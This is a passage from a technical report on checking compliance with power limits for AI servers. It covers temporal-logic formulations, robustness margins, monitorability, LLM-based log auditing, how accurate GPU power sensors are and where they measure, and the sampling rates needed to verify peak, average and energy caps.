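and the server passes. But a sliding window can start at 2:07:30. It then covers only the stretch at 9.8 kW, so its average is 9.8 kW and the server fails. Nor does the failure depend on picking the worst moment. A window that starts $x$ minutes after 2:00, for $x$ up to 7.5, has an average of $9.0 + 1.6x/15$ kW, so any start after 2:00 and before 2:15 shows a breach.

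For the same reason, the fixed rule is sensitive to clock differences. If the verifier's quarter-hours began one minute later than the operator's, the verifier's first average would be about 9.1 kW. A rule with fixed windows should therefore specify whose clock sets the boundaries.

An operator who wants to exploit fixed windows can go much further than this. Under a 9 kW limit, each 15-minute window allows 2.25 kWh, enough for 13.5 minutes at 10 kW. A server can stay off for the first 1.5 minutes of one window, then run at 10 kW for the rest of that window and the first 13.5 minutes of the next. It then draws 10 kW for 27 minutes in a row without exceeding either window's allowance. The clock-hour budget has the same weakness. If the server draws 9 kW from 2:30 to 3:30 and 7 kW for the rest of both clock hours, it uses exactly 8 kWh in each clock hour but 9 kWh between 2:30 and 3:30.

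Fixed 15-minute windows are the sensible choice for billing because four energy counter readings per hour are enough to check the limit. Sliding windows suit limits that protect equipment, because a transformer heats up the same way whenever the 15 minutes begin. They require a denser log, with an energy reading at every moment a window might start.

### Total time above a cap

A cap that allows brief excursions is awkward to write in ordinary STL, because "always" forbids any excursion, "eventually" requires only one compliant moment, and neither can express a total duration. Chen and colleagues add an operator for this in Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic (CT-STL). The formula $\mathbf{C}^{\tau}_I\,\varphi$ is true if $\varphi$ is true for a total of at least $\tau$ within the interval $I$, even if that time is not continuous.

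The operator sets a minimum, but the time allowed above a cap is a maximum. Chen and colleagues turn the maximum into a minimum by counting the time at or below the cap instead. Being above 10 kW for at most 60 of the 3,600 seconds in an hour is the same as being at or below 10 kW for at least 3,540 of them. With one reading per second, this gives the last row of the table.

IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for connecting small generators and batteries to the grid, already sets limits of this kind on voltage. It forbids equipment from ever pushing the voltage above twice its nominal peak, and allows no more than 1.6 milliseconds in total above 1.7 times the peak in any one-minute window. Lower thresholds have longer allowances, and the conditions are joined by "and". A rule for AI servers could follow the same pattern, allowing perhaps 60 seconds per hour above 10 kW, 5 seconds above 11 kW and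 none above 11.5 kW.

For a sampled log, ordinary STL can express such a limit if a programmer lists every possible choice of 3,540 seconds from the 3,600 and joins the choices with "or". The list would have more than $10^{130}$ entries, so in practice the logic needs a new operator, as Chen and colleagues say. But their claim that ordinary STL cannot express such limits at all is too strong for sampled logs, which are the case they treat. Their checking program sorts the values in a sliding window, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the log.

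### The robustness margin

True or false is often less than a verifier wants to know, because a server that peaked at 9.99 kW and one that peaked at 6 kW both meet a 10 kW cap. STL therefore has a second set of rules, which give a formula a number in place of a truth value. This number is the robustness margin, $\rho$. For a threshold test it is the distance to the limit, and the operators combine distances:

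$$\rho(P \le c,\,t) = c - P(t), \qquad \rho(\neg\varphi,\,t) = -\rho(\varphi,\,t),$$

$$\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\,t) = \min\big(\rho(\varphi,t),\,\rho(\psi,t)\big),$$

$$\rho(\mathbf{G}_I\,\varphi,\,t) = \min_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi,\,t'), \qquad \rho(\mathbf{F}_I\,\varphi,\,t) = \max_{t' \in t+I} \rho(\varphi,\,t').$$

A positive margin means that the record satisfies the formula, and a negative one that it violates it. For the peak cap the rules reduce to

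$$\rho = \min_t\,\big(10 - P(t)\big) = 10 - \max_t P(t),$$

so the margin is set by the single highest reading. In the half-hour described above, that reading is 9.8 kW and the margin is +0.2 kW. Suppose the server then runs at 6.8 kW until 3:00. Its margins for the clock hour are:

| Condition | Highest value | Limit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 9.8 kW | 10 kW | +0.2 kW |
| 15-minute average, fixed windows | 9.0 kW | 9 kW | 0 |
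| 15-minute average, sliding windows | 9.8 kW | 9 kW | −0.8 kW |
| Energy in the clock hour | 7.9 kWh | 8 kWh | +0.1 kWh |

Chen and colleagues prove that the verdict stays the same if every tested value shifts by less than the size of the margin. The peak verdict here would stay the same if each reading were off by less than 0.2 kW, so it is useful to compare the margin with the meter's accuracy. The server passes the fixed-window average test with a margin of zero, so any upward correction to the average would reverse that verdict.

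*Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the size of a margin depends on the units of measurement, though its sign does not. If a rule joins the peak cap and the energy budget with "and", the combined margin is the smaller of the two numbers. For margins of +0.2 kW and +0.1 kWh, that is 0.1, but if the energy is given in watt-hours, the numbers become 0.2 and 100, and the combined margin becomes 0.2. Dividing each margin by its limit avoids this problem, giving 2% for the peak and 1.25% for the budget.

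The margin also records only the size of a breach at its worst moment, not how long the breach lasted. One second at 10.3 kW and a day at 10.3 kW both score −0.3 kW, so a regulator who wants penalties to match the seriousness of a breach should also measure the time or the energy above the cap.

For CT-STL's counting operator, the margin is the $\tau$-th largest value in the interval, so the excursions that the rule permits don't affect it. Suppose that five of six readings must be at or below 10 kW ($\tau = 5$), and the log shows 9.7, 9.9, 10.6, 9.5, 9.8 and 9.6. The individual margins are 0.3, 0.1, −0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and the fifth largest is +0.1 kW. Under a strict peak cap, the margin for the same log is −0.6 kW.

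### What a finite log can confirm or refute

Some rules apply indefinitely, but a log covers only a finite period. Computer scientists call a rule monitorable if a finite record can settle it, and they have only recently worked out what this means for rules that involve clock time. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) applies the three verdicts to records in which the time of each event matters. One of its examples requires event $a$ within 10 seconds and no event $b$ for 20 seconds. If $a$ occurs at second 3 and another event, $c$, at second 7, the verdict at second 13 is undecided because $b$ could still occur too early. By second 22 the rule is satisfied, even if nothing more has happened, provided the record shows that monitoring continued.

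Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, prove which MTL formulas allow which verdicts. Operators with a time bound never cause trouble, however deeply they nest. What matters is where the operators without a bound sit. If every unbounded "until" lies under an even number of negations, a monitor can always detect that the rule has been satisfied. If every one lies under an odd number, a monitor can always detect a violation. An "always" is a negated "eventually", so it adds a negation. For limits on power, the results work out as follows:

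| Rule | Can a log confirm it? | Can a log refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power stays at or below 10 kW throughout March | Yes | Yes |
| Power stays at or below 10 kW for ever | No | Yes |
| The operator will switch the server off some day | Yes | No |
| The server obeys every future order within 60 seconds | No | Yes |
| The server obeys every future order some day | No | No |

The last row shows why a duty to curtail needs a deadline. Without one, an operator who has ignored an order for a year is not yet in breach, because they might still comply later. Adding a deadline makes a violation provable. If the rule also has an end date, compliance becomes provable once the deadlines for the final orders have passed. Reporting periods provide such an end date for other limits, so a verifier who could never certify "never above 10 kW" can certify "never above 10 kW in March".

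Whether a program can tell in advance that a rule is monitorable depends on how the rule is written. Grosen and colleagues study rules written as timed automata, which are abstract machines with states and clocks. If each input allows the machine only one move, an algorithm can decide whether the rule is monitorable and compute the shortest wait before any verdict. If an input may allow several moves, they prove that no algorithm can decide monitorability for every rule. *Runtime Verification* leaves the question open for another formalism, full timed linear temporal logic. The six limits above don't need such an algorithm because they are simple enough to judge by eye. For the curtailment order with $d = 60$ and $h = 3{,}600$, the earliest possible breach is at 60 seconds, if power is still at or above $c$, and the earliest possible confirmation is at 3,600 seconds, if the server was already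 below $c$ when the order came.

A checker tends to confirm violations earlier in a run than compliance. Chen and colleagues simulated a small electricity grid for 60 seconds under the IEEE voltage limits. In a run with short circuits, their checker confirmed a violation within the first 0.08 seconds. In a run without them, it could confirm compliance only near the end, because a few milliseconds of high voltage in the remaining time would have used up the allowance.

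On an unfinished log, their checker tracks the lowest and highest margins that any continuation could produce, an idea they take from Deshmukh and colleagues. The example server's power must lie between 0 and 12 kW, so each future reading has a peak margin between −2 and +10 kW. If the highest reading in the first half of an hour is 9.8 kW, the final margin lies between −2 and +0.2 kW, so the verdict is undecided. After one reading of 10.3 kW, the range is −2 to −0.3 kW, so a breach is certain. A program can treat a missing reading the same way as a future one.

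A program can also use the physical maximum to confirm compliance before the period ends. If the server has used 6 kWh by 2:50, it can use at most another 2 kWh by 3:00, so it is certain to stay within its budget.

These theorems concern the readings, not the power itself, and they assume that the monitor sees every event that matters.

### Language models as auditors

A possible alternative to writing a formula is to give a language model the contract and the logs and ask whether the operator complied. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) tested this approach on logs of AI agents' actions. The agents planned truck deliveries, cooked in a text game or carried out simulated science experiments, under rules such as "deliver package 3 before package 2". Some auditors were language models that read the log and the rules and listed the violations. In the other method,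 a language model only labelled what was true at each step, and a conventional program checked the labels against formulas in linear temporal logic, which handles the order of events but not clock time.

The divided method did better in all three settings, and even small models working as labellers beat the largest models working as sole judges. This held although the labels for the truck deliveries were only about 78% accurate. Giving the judges correct labels for every step did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble following a pattern over time rather than recognising single events. (The comparison favours the formal checker somewhat, since the same checker with perfect labels defined the right answers.)

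The researchers then removed the labelling problem by using artificial logs of random events. The models had to determine whether event A occurred and event B came later. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000. Frontier models, the most capable at the time, did well on this rule but declined in the same way on a more complex one. Accuracy also dropped as the researchers added rules, up to 20 at once, or more facts per step. Neither rewording the rules nor adding the formula itself reliably helped.

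The models in the study, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are much less capable than today's and had to answer without tools. A current model working as an agent would probably write a short program to check the log, which is effectively the division of labour the study recommends. There is even more reason to use a program for power logs, because labelling a reading means comparing it with 10 rather than interpreting language, and one day of readings at 100-millisecond intervals has 864,000 rows per GPU, far more than the longest gap in the tests.

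Alamdari and colleagues prove that, given correct labels, their checker never reports a violation or a success that later events could overturn. It may sometimes return "not yet" when the verdict is already settled. The proof doesn't cover translating the contract's wording into a formula, and they warn that vague language may be hard to capture. A language model could draft that translation, but someone would still have to check whether it used fixed or sliding windows, because both formulas are valid and the example server passes only one of them.

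## What do the power meters in AI servers record?

The conditions in the previous section treat the server's power $P(t)$ as known. In practice it has to be measured, and an AI data centre has meters at several points between the chip and the grid connection. Each meter has its own measurement boundary, the set of equipment whose consumption it includes. Two accurate meters can therefore give readings that differ by kilowatts for what an operator calls the same server. A single sensor can also give different peaks, depending on which of its readings the operator logs.

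### From the chip to the grid connection

The innermost meter is a sensor on the GPU's circuit board. Current entering the board flows through shunt resistors, which have a small, known resistance. A monitoring chip measures the voltage across them, which gives the current and therefore the power. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, found these parts on most Nvidia boards they examined. Some older and cheaper models lack them and estimate power from how active the GPU's circuits are.

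The board reading includes the GPU's memory. It leaves out the server's main processors (CPUs), main memory, fans, drives, network cards and power supply losses. On recent data-centre products, Nvidia also provides a reading for the "module", which combines the GPU with a supported Nvidia CPU and other components, and another for the GPU's memory alone. A rule about "GPU power" should specify which reading it applies to. Adding the memory reading to the board reading would count the memory twice.

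A small management computer inside the server can report the whole machine's power. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) takes this reading once a second on a server with two of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, then subtracts the separate readings for the GPUs, CPUs and memory. The remainder is the power used by the fans, drives and circuit boards, plus the power lost in the power supplies and voltage regulators.

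A rack's power distribution unit feeds all the equipment in the rack. The facility meter at the grid connection also measures the power used by cooling and lighting, and the losses in the site's electrical equipment. Niu and colleagues class the rack units and the servers' management interfaces as coarse-grained sources.

| Meter | Includes | Leaves out | Reports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
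| GPU board sensor | GPU and its memory | CPUs, main memory, fans, drives, power-supply losses | About every 100 ms on an A100 or H100 | ±5 W according to Nvidia in 2023, about ±5% in tests |
| Server sensor | The whole server, on most designs | Other equipment in the rack, cooling | From ten times a second to once in five minutes | 1% and 5% on two HPE systems |
| Rack distribution unit | Every server and switch in the rack | Cooling, losses upstream | Depends on the model | On the data sheet or calibration certificate |
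| Facility meter | The whole site | Nothing on the site | Usually every 15 to 60 minutes for billing | On the data sheet or calibration certificate |

The more equipment a meter covers, the less its readings show about any one machine. Readings from a facility meter can settle a dispute about a grid contract, but they can't show which of a thousand servers exceeded 10 kW.

### Average, instantaneous value or running total

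Most logs of GPU power come from one of three pieces of Nvidia software. NVML is a library that other programs call, nvidia-smi is a command-line tool built on it, and DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) monitors many GPUs together. DCGM gives each quantity a field number, and three of the fields concern consumption:

| Field | Nvidia's definition | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| 155 | Power usage in watts | A smoothed average |
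| 157 | Current instantaneous power usage in watts | The latest measurement |
| 156 | Total energy in millijoules since the driver was last reloaded | A running total |

Wang and colleagues logged field 155 for their serving dataset, so its rows are smoothed, although the field's definition in Nvidia's *Field Identifiers* doesn't mention smoothing. They plan to log field 157 in future releases. In nvidia-smi, the average power reading covers the last second.

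Suppose a GPU idling at 120 W jumps to 700 W for 0.2 seconds. The highest one-second average is

$$0.2 \times 700 + 0.8 \times 120 = 236 \text{ W},$$

so a log of one-second averages would show the GPU comfortably within a 500 W cap that it had broken. An instantaneous reading every 100 milliseconds would show 700 W. Apart from the sensor's error, smoothing can only hide a breach of a peak cap, never create one, since an average can't exceed 500 W unless the power did so at some moment.

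Field 156 is an energy counter, so two readings give the average power over the whole interval between them. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) derived GPU power this way in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*. They read the counters once a minute for four weeks on 52 production servers with four H100s each. A one-second average read at the same rate would have covered only one second of each minute.

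*Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) also uses the counter as its main measure, because one-second averages can't resolve short periods of decode. Field 156 suits an energy budget or a 15-minute average, while field 157 is better for a peak cap if the operator logs it often enough.

However, the counter restarts when the GPU's driver reloads. On Linux, the driver unloads when no program is using the GPU, unless the operator has turned on persistence mode. A logger that connects briefly once a minute could therefore lose the record of energy used since its previous reading. The restart appears in the log as a drop in the total.

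Software updates can also change a field's name or how its reading is calculated. Nvidia renamed field 155 from POWER_USAGE to BOARD_POWER_WATTS and field 157 from POWER_USAGE_INSTANT to BOARD_POWER_RAW_WATTS, so a rule should cite the field numbers. On the RTX 3090 and related cards, Yang and colleagues found that the default reading in nvidia-smi averaged over one second until March 2023, over 100 milliseconds in driver version 530, and over one second again after that. An operator could have changed the recorded peak power of an unchanged workload by updating the driver.

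### Sensors that measure a quarter of the time

Yang and colleagues worked out most of this behaviour by experiment because Nvidia's documentation was vague. They tested more than 70 GPUs of over 25 models, including ten A100s and ten H100s. Their test program alternated between sleeping and doing arithmetic, so the true power was a square wave whose timing they controlled. For about 20 cards they had physical access to, they also placed an external meter between the power supply and the GPU and recorded its output 5,000 times a second.

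In tests, an A100 updated its power reading only about every 100 milliseconds, no matter how often a program requested it. A V100 (an older data-centre GPU) updated its reading about every 20 milliseconds.

They then investigated how much of each interval a reading covers. If a reading averages over the full 100 milliseconds, a square wave that repeats every 100 milliseconds should give a constant value halfway between high and low. An RTX 3090 behaved this way, but the readings on an A100 swung up and down, which suggested a shorter averaging window. The researchers simulated the readings that windows of different lengths would produce, and a 25-millisecond window matched the real readings best.

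The A100's sensor therefore measures power during only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. The H100's instantaneous reading has the same gap, but its default reading is a one-second average. In one test, four runs of the same computation on an A100 produced readings from 80 to 200 W, depending on when the measurement windows fell.

The error can be large in either direction. Suppose a workload repeats every 100 milliseconds, drawing 700 W for 25 of them and 200 W for the other 75. Its true average is 325 W, but every reading is 700 W if the window coincides with the burst and 200 W if it misses the burst. Users can't control when the windows start, because the sensor begins measuring when the machine boots.

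Nvidia's documentation gave the sensor's error as ±5 W at any power. Yang and colleagues compared the sensor with the external meter under steady load and found an error that grew in proportion to the power and was mostly within ±5%, which would be 35 W on a 700 W GPU. They attribute it to manufacturing tolerances in the shunt resistors. The error differed from card to card, with no clear pattern by model or manufacturer, but it was very consistent on each one, so a verifier could remove most of it by calibrating each card once.

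To correct for the gaps in time, the researchers recommend this procedure:

1. Run the program at least 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds, with eight short pauses so that the sensor's windows fall on different parts of it.
2. Repeat the whole trial four times, with random delays in between.
3. Discard the readings from the start, while the reported power is still rising, and shift the rest to line up with the GPU's activity.

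Across nine workloads, including image recognition and language processing, this cut the average error in energy from 39.27% to 4.89%. Nearly all of the remaining error matched the individual card's steady error.

These corrections suit a laboratory better than a compliance check, because a verifier can't insert pauses into last month's workload. Irregular user traffic probably has a similar effect over a long period, since some bursts fall inside the sensor's windows and others fall outside. That improves estimates of monthly energy, but it can't recover a 50-millisecond peak that fell between two windows. It is also unclear whether the energy counter avoids the gaps. Wassermann and colleagues describe it as continuously integrated, but Yang and colleagues tested the power readings, not the counter, and a counter that added up those readings would have the same gaps.

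### Newer Nvidia chips and AMD accelerators

The 25% figure describes hardware and drivers from 2023. *Kareus* (2026), a study of energy use in training, still reports an NVML sampling interval of about 100 milliseconds and repeats each measured step for five seconds to get a stable figure. It also lets the GPU cool for five seconds between measurements, because a chip's temperature affects how much power it draws for the same work.

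Blackwell GPUs report power through the same interfaces. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) covers servers with eight B200s or eight B300s, rated at 1,000 and 1,100 W per GPU respectively. It polls the NVML power reading 20 times a second on only one of the eight GPUs and assumes that the others draw about the same. That is reasonable for a benchmark that divides its work evenly, but a compliance log would need readings from all eight. The 25% window and the 5% error may not apply to these chips, and checking them would require repeating Yang and colleagues' tests.

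Some new hardware provides fewer power readings. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) examines Nvidia's GB10, a chip for small machines outside data centres. The chip has detailed counters for instructions, memory traffic and temperature, but no power or energy reading for its CPU, its memory or the chip as a whole. An operator would need an external meter.

AMD's sensors have had less scrutiny. *PowerSensor3* (2025), which presents an open-source external meter, notes that few studies have examined their accuracy. In the most detailed recent work, *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026), McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues tested 512 MI250X GPUs in the Frontier supercomputer and, in a machine called Portage, 480 MI300As, which each combine a CPU and a GPU in one package. As in the Nvidia study, they ran a square-wave workload, here alternating one second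 idle with one second at full power.

AMD's software also smooths its power readings, over a window that AMD doesn't document. On the MI250X, the average reading took a few seconds to climb from idle to full power, so it never reached full power during the one-second bursts. The MI300A's reading took about half a second. Both chips also have an energy counter that updates every millisecond. When McDaniel and colleagues calculated power from successive counter readings, the result followed each burst within a few milliseconds, and its steady level agreed with the smoothed reading. On AMD hardware, the counter is therefore the better source for both peaks and totals, if the logger reads it fast enough.

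In the AMD study, power readings also depended on where the sensor was. HPE, which built both machines, fitted separate sensors, updating every 100 milliseconds, outside the chip packages. HPE's own tests found them accurate to within 5% on Frontier's design and 1% on Portage's. On Frontier, power calculated from the on-chip counter was consistently about 9% lower than the outside sensor's reading. McDaniel and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to energy lost between the two sensors, where the supply voltage steps down. Such a GPU could therefore meet a 500 W limit when measured on the chip, at 480 W, but exceed it when measured just outside, at about 527 W.

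On Portage, two of the four packages in each server share their supply with network cards, which adds about 30 W to their outside readings. McDaniel and colleagues subtract this extra power. A verifier who didn't know about the shared supply would conclude that those two packages drew more power than the other two.

### Checks against laboratory meters

Researchers at RWTH Aachen University and elsewhere have compared the built-in sensors with precision power analysers connected at the servers' power supplies. For *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) connected a calibrated analyser to a server with four H100s and trained hundreds of small image-recognition models, mostly on a single GPU. The analyser's error was 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of the measuring range.

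Their first result is that the logging software sometimes missed most of its readings. A benchmark program was supposed to query nvidia-smi ten times a second, which should have produced about 118 readings in an average training round of 11.8 seconds. In 39% of rounds it recorded 10 or fewer, and the energy figures for those rounds were too low. Across individual rounds, the correlation between the logged energy and the analyser's measurement was 0.64. It rose to 0.99 when the program called NVML directly, so the GPU's sensor wasn't the problem. A verifier can catch this fault by counting the rows in the log.

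Over complete training runs, the figures from nvidia-smi also had a correlation of 0.99 with the analyser's but were consistently lower. For runs on one GPU, the median energy was 67 Wh and the median error 8.3 Wh, or about 12%. The comparison depends on an estimate of the GPUs' share of the energy, because the analyser measured the whole server and the researchers had to subtract what everything else used.

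With the server idle, the analyser's total exceeded the combined GPU, CPU and memory readings by 783 W. The gap grew to 941 W under a program that stressed the CPUs and memory. The power that the component sensors miss is therefore too large to ignore and varies too much to treat as a constant. Heavy GPU work would presumably widen the gap further, because power-supply losses and fan speeds rise with the load.

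*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for two other Nvidia GPUs, the L40 and the Quadro RTX 5000. While the GPU's load was stable, server power rose almost perfectly linearly with the GPU reading, with a constant offset for the rest of the machine. The two findings are compatible if the host computer was doing much the same work throughout the second study, but a verifier can't assume this about a production server.

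Software can also fill gaps in measurements with guesses. Code Carbon, a popular tool for estimating emissions, assumed that the memory in Kocher and colleagues' server drew 750 W, based on its size, but the measured figure was 12 W. The excess happened to offset most of the power that no component sensor recorded, so the tool's total was only about 10% too low. An operator's energy report may contain similar estimates, so a verifier should ask which figures came from a meter.

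Another comparison from Aachen, *Accuracy Analysis of Power Sensors in Compute Servers*, tested a Dell server containing an A100 and several older GPUs. The server's own sensor agreed with the analyser but gave at most one reading a minute, so a change in load could appear up to a minute late. (Kocher and colleagues say such sensors usually report once every five minutes.) The CPU and GPU sensors responded sooner but missed part of the increase in power.

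The poster also reports that polling the GPU's power sensors reduced the consumption they were measuring, because the GPU lowered its clock speed. An external meter avoids this side effect, and someone other than the operator can control it, which matters if its log is to serve as evidence.

### One workload at four boundaries

The example server from the previous section, with its three limits, shows what these differences do to a verdict. Suppose it serves a steady load for a full clock hour and each of its eight GPU board sensors reads 950 W, or 7.6 kW in total. The CPUs and main memory draw another 1.0 kW, and the fans, drives, network cards and circuit boards 1.1 kW. The power supplies are 94% efficient, so the draw at the wall socket is

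$$\frac{7.6 + 1.0 + 1.1}{0.94} \approx 10.3 \text{ kW}.$$

Assume that all the readings are exact. The same hour then produces these results:

| Measurement boundary | Power | Peak limit (10 kW) | Average limit (9 kW) | Energy limit (8 kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU boards | 7.6 kW | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| GPUs, CPUs and main memory | 8.6 kW | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| All components, before supply losses | 9.7 kW | Pass | Fail | Fail |
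| Wall socket | 10.3 kW | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The server is within all three limits when its power is measured at the GPU boundary, but over them when it is measured at the wall. At a site with a power usage effectiveness of 1.2, the server's share of the facility's consumption would be about 12.4 kW, which is more than the server itself can draw.

Where to measure power depends on the purpose of the limit. A grid operator or landlord has to supply the fans and the conversion losses along with the chips, so a limit meant to protect wiring or grid capacity should apply to power measured at the wall or further out. A limit meant to stand in for computation is better applied to power measured at the GPU boards, which excludes the power used by the fans.

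A verifier who has only GPU logs can still check a limit on the power a server draws at the wall, but needs upper and lower bounds on the power the GPU sensors don't measure. If the GPUs draw 7.6 kW in total and the rest of the server, including its losses, could add between 1.8 and 3.0 kW, the server draws between 9.4 and 10.6 kW at the wall. The verifier then can't tell whether it exceeds a 10 kW limit, however accurate the GPU sensors are.

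## How often must power be sampled?

How often power must be sampled depends on the limit. Checking an energy budget takes only two readings of a reliable energy counter, one at each end of the period, however much power varied in between. Checking a cap on peak power takes readings so close together that power could not rise above the cap and fall back between them. For the example server with eight GPUs, that can require twenty readings a second. The table gives the requirement for several limits on that server and for a ban on training.

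| Limit | What the log needs to show compliance |
|---|---|
| 8 kWh in each clock hour | An energy counter reading every hour, on the hour |
| 9 kW average, fixed quarter-hours | A counter reading at each boundary |
| 9 kW average, sliding 15-minute window | A counter reading every minute, if each minute averages 8.5 kW |
| 10 kW peak | A power reading every 50 ms, if all readings are 9 kW and power changes by at most 40 kW per second |
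| At most 60 seconds per hour above 10 kW | About 180 power readings at random times in the hour, none above 10 kW (95% confidence) |
| Inference allowed, training forbidden | Two power readings per second, each averaged over half a second or less (in simulation) |

### Energy and average power

A counter is sound if it does not restart between the two readings and does not rely on a sensor that measures only part of the time. Extra readings would show when the server used the energy but would not change the total. An average over a fixed 15-minute interval likewise needs only one counter reading at each end of the interval.

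A sliding average needs more, because a window can begin between two readings. Suppose the log has a counter reading every minute, and each minute averages 8.5 kW. A 15-minute window that starts partway through a minute contains 14 whole minutes, the end of one minute and the beginning of another. The two partial minutes add up to one minute. At worst, the server drew its hardware maximum of 12 kW during both parts, so the window's average is at most

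$$\frac{14 \times 8.5 + 1 \times 12}{15} \approx 8.7 \text{ kW},$$

and the server complies. With a counter reading every five minutes, the partial intervals add up to five minutes and the same calculation gives 9.7 kW. The verdict is then undecided, although the server's power may have been perfectly steady.

### The highest power between two readings

Two power readings say nothing about a peak between them unless the verifier also knows how fast power can change. Suppose it changes by at most $L$ watts per second, and the log has a reading $P_1$ at time $t_1$ and a reading $P_2$ at time $t_2$, $D$ seconds later. At any time $t$ between the two, power has had only $t - t_1$ seconds to climb from $P_1$, and it has only $t_2 - t$ seconds to fall back to $P_2$. So

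$$P(t) \le P_1 + L\,(t - t_1) \quad \text{and} \quad P(t) \le P_2 + L\,(t_2 - t).$$

Adding the two inequalities removes $t$ and gives the bound

$$P(t) \le \frac{P_1 + P_2 + L D}{2}.$$

The corresponding lower bound is well known in optimization. *Regret Analysis of Global Optimization in Univariate Functions with Lipschitz Derivatives* (Gokcesu and Gokcesu, 2021) uses it to find the lowest value a function could reach between two samples, and analyses an algorithm that takes its next sample wherever the function could be lowest. A verifier working from a past log can't take more samples, so the original readings have to be close enough together.

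Take the example server's 10 kW peak cap, two readings of 9 kW and $L = 40$ kW per second. If the readings are 100 milliseconds apart, the bound is

$$\frac{9 + 9 + 40 \times 0.1}{2} = 11 \text{ kW}.$$

The readings don't settle whether the server complied, because it may have stayed at 9 kW throughout or climbed to 11 kW and come back between readings. If the readings are 50 milliseconds apart, the server's power can't have exceeded 10 kW, so it complied.

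The interval can be longer if the server stays further below its cap. For two equal readings $P$ and a cap $c$, the bound stays within the cap if $D \le 2(c - P)/L$. Here $c - P$ is the robustness margin of the readings, so doubling the margin doubles the permitted interval:

| Both readings | Margin | Longest interval that shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kW | 2 kW | 100 ms |
| 9 kW | 1 kW | 50 ms |
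| 9.5 kW | 0.5 kW | 25 ms |
| 9.9 kW | 0.1 kW | 5 ms |

An operator with a slow meter could therefore prove compliance by running the server at lower power. This won't work if the server can reach 12 kW within one sampling interval even from the lowest power at which it normally runs.

$D$ has to be the actual gap between two readings, which can be longer than the logger's nominal interval. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) reports sampling one machine ten times a second and another once a second. The longest gaps were 0.18 and 1.04 seconds, respectively. With a gap of 0.18 seconds between two readings of 9 kW, the formula gives 12.6 kW, which is more than the example server can draw. One such late reading is enough to leave a whole hour undecided. McDaniel and colleagues point out that a program can also read a value at a different time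 from when the sensor measured it. The sensor's own timestamps, where they exist, are therefore a better source for $D$.

$L$ is not needed if the rule tolerates short excursions. If the rule forbids the server only from staying above 10 kW continuously for 100 milliseconds or longer, instantaneous readings every 100 milliseconds are enough to show compliance, because any forbidden excursion would contain at least one reading.

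The argument from margins also works for more complicated conditions. *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2007) examines when a formula in a restricted form of metric temporal logic that holds for the samples must also hold for the continuous signal. The robustness margin on the samples has to be larger than the distance the signal could stray between them, and the samples have to be dense enough for the time intervals in the formula. *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic* (Furia and Rossi, 2009) addresses a similar question without using margins, but its main results cover only formulas in which no time operator sits inside another. The peak cap has this form, but the curtailment order has an "always" inside an "eventually", so a verifier would need the approach based on margins for that order.

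### Where the limit on the rate of change comes from

The bound is only as reliable as the value used for $L$, and the verifier can't safely estimate $L$ from the log being checked, because widely spaced readings understate fast changes.

Smoothing causes the same problem in logs that look much finer. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak*, measured how quickly the power of an Nvidia RTX 4090 changed while it served a language model. Their logger polled the card every 50 milliseconds, but the card updated its power reading only about every half second, so the logger would usually have recorded each value about ten times. The card's software may also have averaged power over as much as a second. With a one-second average, a 450 W card that jumped instantly to full power would appear to climb at no more than 450 watts per second. The average rate they recorded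 under heavy load, 45.6 watts per second, is useful for comparing software settings but much too low to serve as $L$.

Using faster measurements from energy counters, McDaniel and colleagues saw an AMD MI250X, whose power limit is 560 W, go from idle to full power within a few milliseconds. A rise of 400 W in 5 milliseconds would be 80 kW per second for one chip. If eight such chips rose together, $L$ would be 640 kW per second, and a server measured at 9 kW under a 10 kW cap would need a reading about every 3 milliseconds. The 40 kW per second in the example is therefore optimistic for a meter at the GPU boards. It is more plausible at the wall socket, because power supplies store some energy and smooth out the fastest changes, but somebody would have to confirm it by measuring there.

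Observing a server's normal work is a poor way to estimate $L$. Wang and colleagues ran one serving configuration three times on an H200. Mean power and energy per token differed by at most 0.7% between runs, but the 99th percentile of one-second power changes ranged from 52 to 61 watts per second. The most extreme changes, which matter for $L$, are presumably even less repeatable.

Software settings also affect how fast power changes. Li and colleagues tested chunked prefill, in which the server splits a long prompt into pieces and processes them alongside the decoding of other requests. With the smallest pieces, the average rate of change fell by about 35%, to 29.8 watts per second, while peak power stayed within 1.5%. At light load the rate fell by only 7%. A value of $L$ measured with chunking on could therefore be too low if the operator later turned it off. A safer method is to switch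 the hardware between idle and full power, record the change with a fast external meter, and add a margin to the measured rate.

For a whole site, the limit on how fast power can change may come from grid rules. According to Li and colleagues, Alberta's system operator already limits AI data centres on its transmission network to changes of 10 MW per minute. If a site with a 100 MW cap keeps to this rate and its power readings are 95 MW, one reading per minute is enough. But the site could break the ramp rule, so a verifier could use this rate as $L$ only with separate evidence that the site kept to it, such as a test of the batteries or controls that slow the changes.

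### Estimating energy from power readings

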